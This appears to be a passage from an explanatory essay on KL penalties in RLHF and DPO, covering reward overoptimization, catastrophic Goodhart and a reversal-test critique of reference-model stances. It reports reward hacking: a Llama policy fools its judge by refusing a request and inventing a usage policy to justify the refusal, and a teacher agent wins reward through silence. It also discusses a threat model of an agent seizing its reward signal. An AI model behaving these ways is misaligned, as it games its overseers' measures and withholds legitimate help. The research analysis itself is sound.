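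DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss at seven values of β. As the models diverged from the reference model, their win rates, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well. Runs with a small β often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model diverged most from the reference model and was the first to deteriorate.

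How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data supports the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy that learns from $M$ comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of $K$ can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

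where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. With $p$ at 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million roughly doubles the useful limit on divergence, from 7.6 to 14.5, and raises the largest possible gain by 38%. The pull should therefore weaken as data accumulate, but slowly. The Bayesian reading gave no such rule.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, but one in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

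### Does the penalty do the protecting?

These curves show that distance from the starting point matters, but Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their runs. When they varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy stop sooner, as early stopping would, and at any given distance it raised only the proxy score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' Pythia tests, a moving reference gave better answers than a fixed one at the same large divergence, which suggests that distance alone doesn't always determine how good the answers are.

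A more recent experiment is consistent with Gao and colleagues' result. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against small judge models that had learned from a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, the policies exploited the judges' errors to a similar degree at every penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1.

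Policies trained with reasoning judges scored highly with the large judge, but some did so by tricking it. A Llama policy learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. On a public creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A rising gold score is therefore good evidence of improvement only if the gold judge is reliable.

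At the optimum, the penalty protects against a reward error only if the reference model already favours the better response. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that when the reference gives two outputs equal probability, the flawed reward alone decides between them. Conversely, if an automatic checker accepts both the right answer and a particular wrong one, the reference model alone sets their ratio. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the wrong one 10%, the ratio stays 4 to 1 at every penalty strength β.

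In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use that fixed ratio as a baseline for studying faulty checkers. They trained a tiny transformer on single-digit multiplication with a checker that accepted some wrong answers. Adding a penalty with β at 0.3 cut the transformer's accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. This drop follows from the formula for the best policy, under which a problem that the starting model solves 10% of the time is solved only about 76% of the time. The penalty kept the policy close to a reference model that was much worse at arithmetic than even the faulty checker.

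### Staying close to an imperfect imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to a reference model is not safe even when that model imitates well-behaved people. Suppose a person would never take some action, but an imitator trained on limited data gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person.

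Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that might describe the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each such program, another behaves identically until some simple event happens for the first time, and then maximises reward. Both fit the data equally well because they have made the same predictions so far. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the switching program keeps at least $2^{-100}$ of the original's weight. A policy that waits for the event and then maximises reward therefore diverges from the imitator by at most 100 bits, or about 69 natural-log units (nats), however long it runs afterwards. More training data helps only by using up simple events that have never happened, which they prove is extraordinarily slow.

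The danger comes from the further assumption that near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward signal. Whether the divergence penalty would deter such a policy depends on how long the policy acts. With β at 0.1, a divergence of 69 nats subtracts 6.9 from the total reward. An agent that can earn up to 1 at every step can soon make up that loss, but a chatbot that earns up to 1 for a single answer cannot.

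Cohen and colleagues also ran a test with a language model, in which an agent played a teacher in a conversation and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral, an open model, played the student and also served as the reference, and the agent could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing, because silence drew empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which more silence was likely under Mixtral too. GPT-3.5 rated the unoptimised teacher better than the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent in 85%.

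A silent teacher is very different from an agent that seizes its reward signal. No real language model is the ideal imitator that the theorem assumes, and the experiment did not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist close to the reference, not that training will find them. The experiment does show that behaviour can change completely in a long conversation even when the total divergence is small. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

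One proposal is a more cautious reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the person it imitates gives it. If one such hypothesis says that the person would never do something, the action gets zero probability, and no policy with finite divergence from the reference can take it. The probabilities then sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. Nobody yet knows how to build this kind of reference model at a practical scale.

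### Rare but enormous reward errors

Even a perfectly trustworthy reference model may not help if the reward's errors are extreme enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as true value plus an error. Their result depends on whether the reward under the reference model is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

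Suppose rewards have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A reward above 1,000 then occurs once in a million responses. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the reference model, raises the average reward by at least 10 at a divergence of only 0.08. Producing rewards above a million once in 100,000 responses gives the same gain at a divergence of 0.00015. A policy can therefore gain any amount of reward with almost no divergence. Its true value is hardly any higher, because it almost always copies the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

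This strategy fails when the reward has a light tail. If the chance of a reward above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, producing rewards above 1,000 in 1% of responses requires a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true value without limit if the error and true value are light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit. They concede that real errors are probably not independent of true value.

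In tests of two open reward models, the reward distributions were mostly close to normal rather than heavy-tailed. A search for token sequences that exploit one of the models, Starling 7B, raised the score only from 0.33 to 2.24. The highest-scoring sequence was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from the reference model by 13.35, while its average reward would rise by about 0.02.

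Catastrophic Goodhart therefore describes a risk with future rewards more than a problem with current ones. Capping the reward prevents the failure. The theorem also proves only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely increase both reward and divergence. They think the risk is greater when developers adjust the penalty to hold divergence at a set value, as Ziegler and colleagues did, because a policy can then raise its reward by making rare errors more extreme.

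### The reversal test

Neither critique establishes whether the reference model is worth staying close to. Economists have found both reasonable and mistaken motives for keeping a status quo, and philosophers have proposed a way to tell them apart. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an *inappropriate* preference for an option because it preserves the current state. Their example is a safe way to raise human intelligence. Many people expect it to have bad consequences, but few of them would want to lower intelligence either. Those who reject both changes must believe that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it.

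Most points on a curve are not peaks, so the current value is unlikely to be at one. Under the reversal test, anyone who opposes both raising and lowering it must therefore explain why the current value is best. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias.

A defender of the status quo can reply in several ways:

- Evolution may have tuned the current value, as it probably did the ratio of heart size to body size. But conditions have changed since, and evolution selected for reproduction, not for good lives.
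- Changing may have costs of its own, as when a country switches to metric units. Bostrom and Ord answer that such costs come once, while the benefits last.
- The change may be risky. That favours staying put only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains.
- Morality may concern only people who will exist whatever we decide, so that creating cleverer people benefits nobody. Those who hold this view must still explain why creating less clever people would be wrong.

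The *double reversal test* addresses all of these replies. Suppose a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly offset the harm. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and intelligence will rise above its old level unless somebody intervenes. If it would be absurd to put the poison back, the higher level must be better, even after counting the risks and drawbacks of change. That would be a strong reason to want the therapy even if there had never been any poison.

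The tests do not always favour change. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would require new clothes, buildings and vehicles, so a preference for the current height passes the tests. The simple test is also less informative about large changes, since an optimum is more likely to lie somewhere in a wide range than in a narrow one.

### What if SFT had given the opposite stance?

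In the earlier example, with a 75% majority for A and β at 1, the best policy gives A 25% of the time if the reference gives it 10% of the time, and 96% if the reference gives it 90%. The choice of SFT data alone can cause such differences. For example, two public datasets left the same Llama network with different stances on immigration. Developers who defend the 25% because it stays close to the reference can ask whether they would defend the 96% for the same reason.

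This swaps the status quo for its opposite, whereas Bostrom and Ord move it a little in each direction. The burden of proof is similar, though. Developers who would reject the 96% need a reason to accept the 25% other than its closeness to the reference. If they would accept both, they are letting the choice of SFT dataset determine how much the raters' wishes count.

Developers could defend the reference model's pull with versions of two replies to Bostrom and Ord. The first is that selection during training has already tuned the model. This is true of its grammar, which was tuned on an enormous amount of text. But SFT selects for imitating its examples, so it doesn't test whether a stance copied from an older chatbot is right. The second is that developers may have to repeat safety tests on a model whose stance has changed, but they run those tests on every new model anyway.

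The best defense of the reference model's pull is that it limits the risk of overoptimizing the reward model. This argument applies equally whether the reference gives an answer a probability of 10% or 90%, so developers can consistently defend both results if the reward model is unreliable far from the reference. But the argument is weak when choosing between two ordinary, fluent answers of a kind that raters have already compared many times, because the reward model is then working within its training data.

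In a version of the double test, a faulty batch of SFT data would lower the model's share of A from 10% to 5%, so the developers add examples that hold it at 10%. Later they remove the faulty batch, and the added examples raise the share to 20%. If they would not delete those examples to get back to 10%, they had no good reason to prefer 10% in the first place.

Developers can more easily give the explanation needed to pass the test for the strength of the pull than for its direction. A developer who has tried several values of β, which sets the strength, and found that quality drops both above and below 0.01 can explain why they chose 0.01.

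### Competence and contested values

The reference model's pull towards fluent text is a safeguard because its fluency is information that the reward lacks. When Xiao and colleagues removed the reference model, they got nonsense. Merely coming first doesn't justify the reference's pull, since nobody would defend a reference model that wrote nonsense 90% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an overview of the field, argues that reinforcement learning also preserves a model's earlier knowledge better than SFT does, because it can adapt the model to a new task without disturbing the rest of the distribution.

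When the reference model is weak, as in the multiplication experiment, its pull is a poor guide to competence. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how a strong penalty for departing from a weak reference caps performance, while a weak penalty lets the policy exploit the reward's errors. A useful reference must also be uncertain where it lacks evidence. According to *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), an overconfident reference can slow or prevent learning even if its average predictions are accurate.

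Some values also pass the swap test. Developers who train a model to refuse requests for help with poisons would never defend the opposite stance, and can explain why. But the KL penalty is a poor way to protect such a value. If the reference model refuses 98% of the time, 60% of raters prefer a helpful answer and β is 0.1, the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty helps 54% of the time. To keep the model refusing, developers need to reward refusals directly.

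On contested questions, the opposite stance is often about as defensible as the one SFT happened to produce. There the pull is a bias unless somebody chose the stance deliberately. A single β cannot treat stance and wording differently, but the KL divergence itself splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(s)\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\Big[\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid s)\big]\Big]$$

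The first part measures how far the shares of each stance $s$ have moved, and the second measures how far the wording has moved within each stance. A developer could keep the reference model in the second part and replace $P_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)$ in the first with openly chosen target shares. With an even split as the target and β set to 1, the best policy in the two-response example gives A 75% of the time, whichever stance the SFT model favored. This approach would require a reliable way to classify stances during training, and someone would still have to justify the target.
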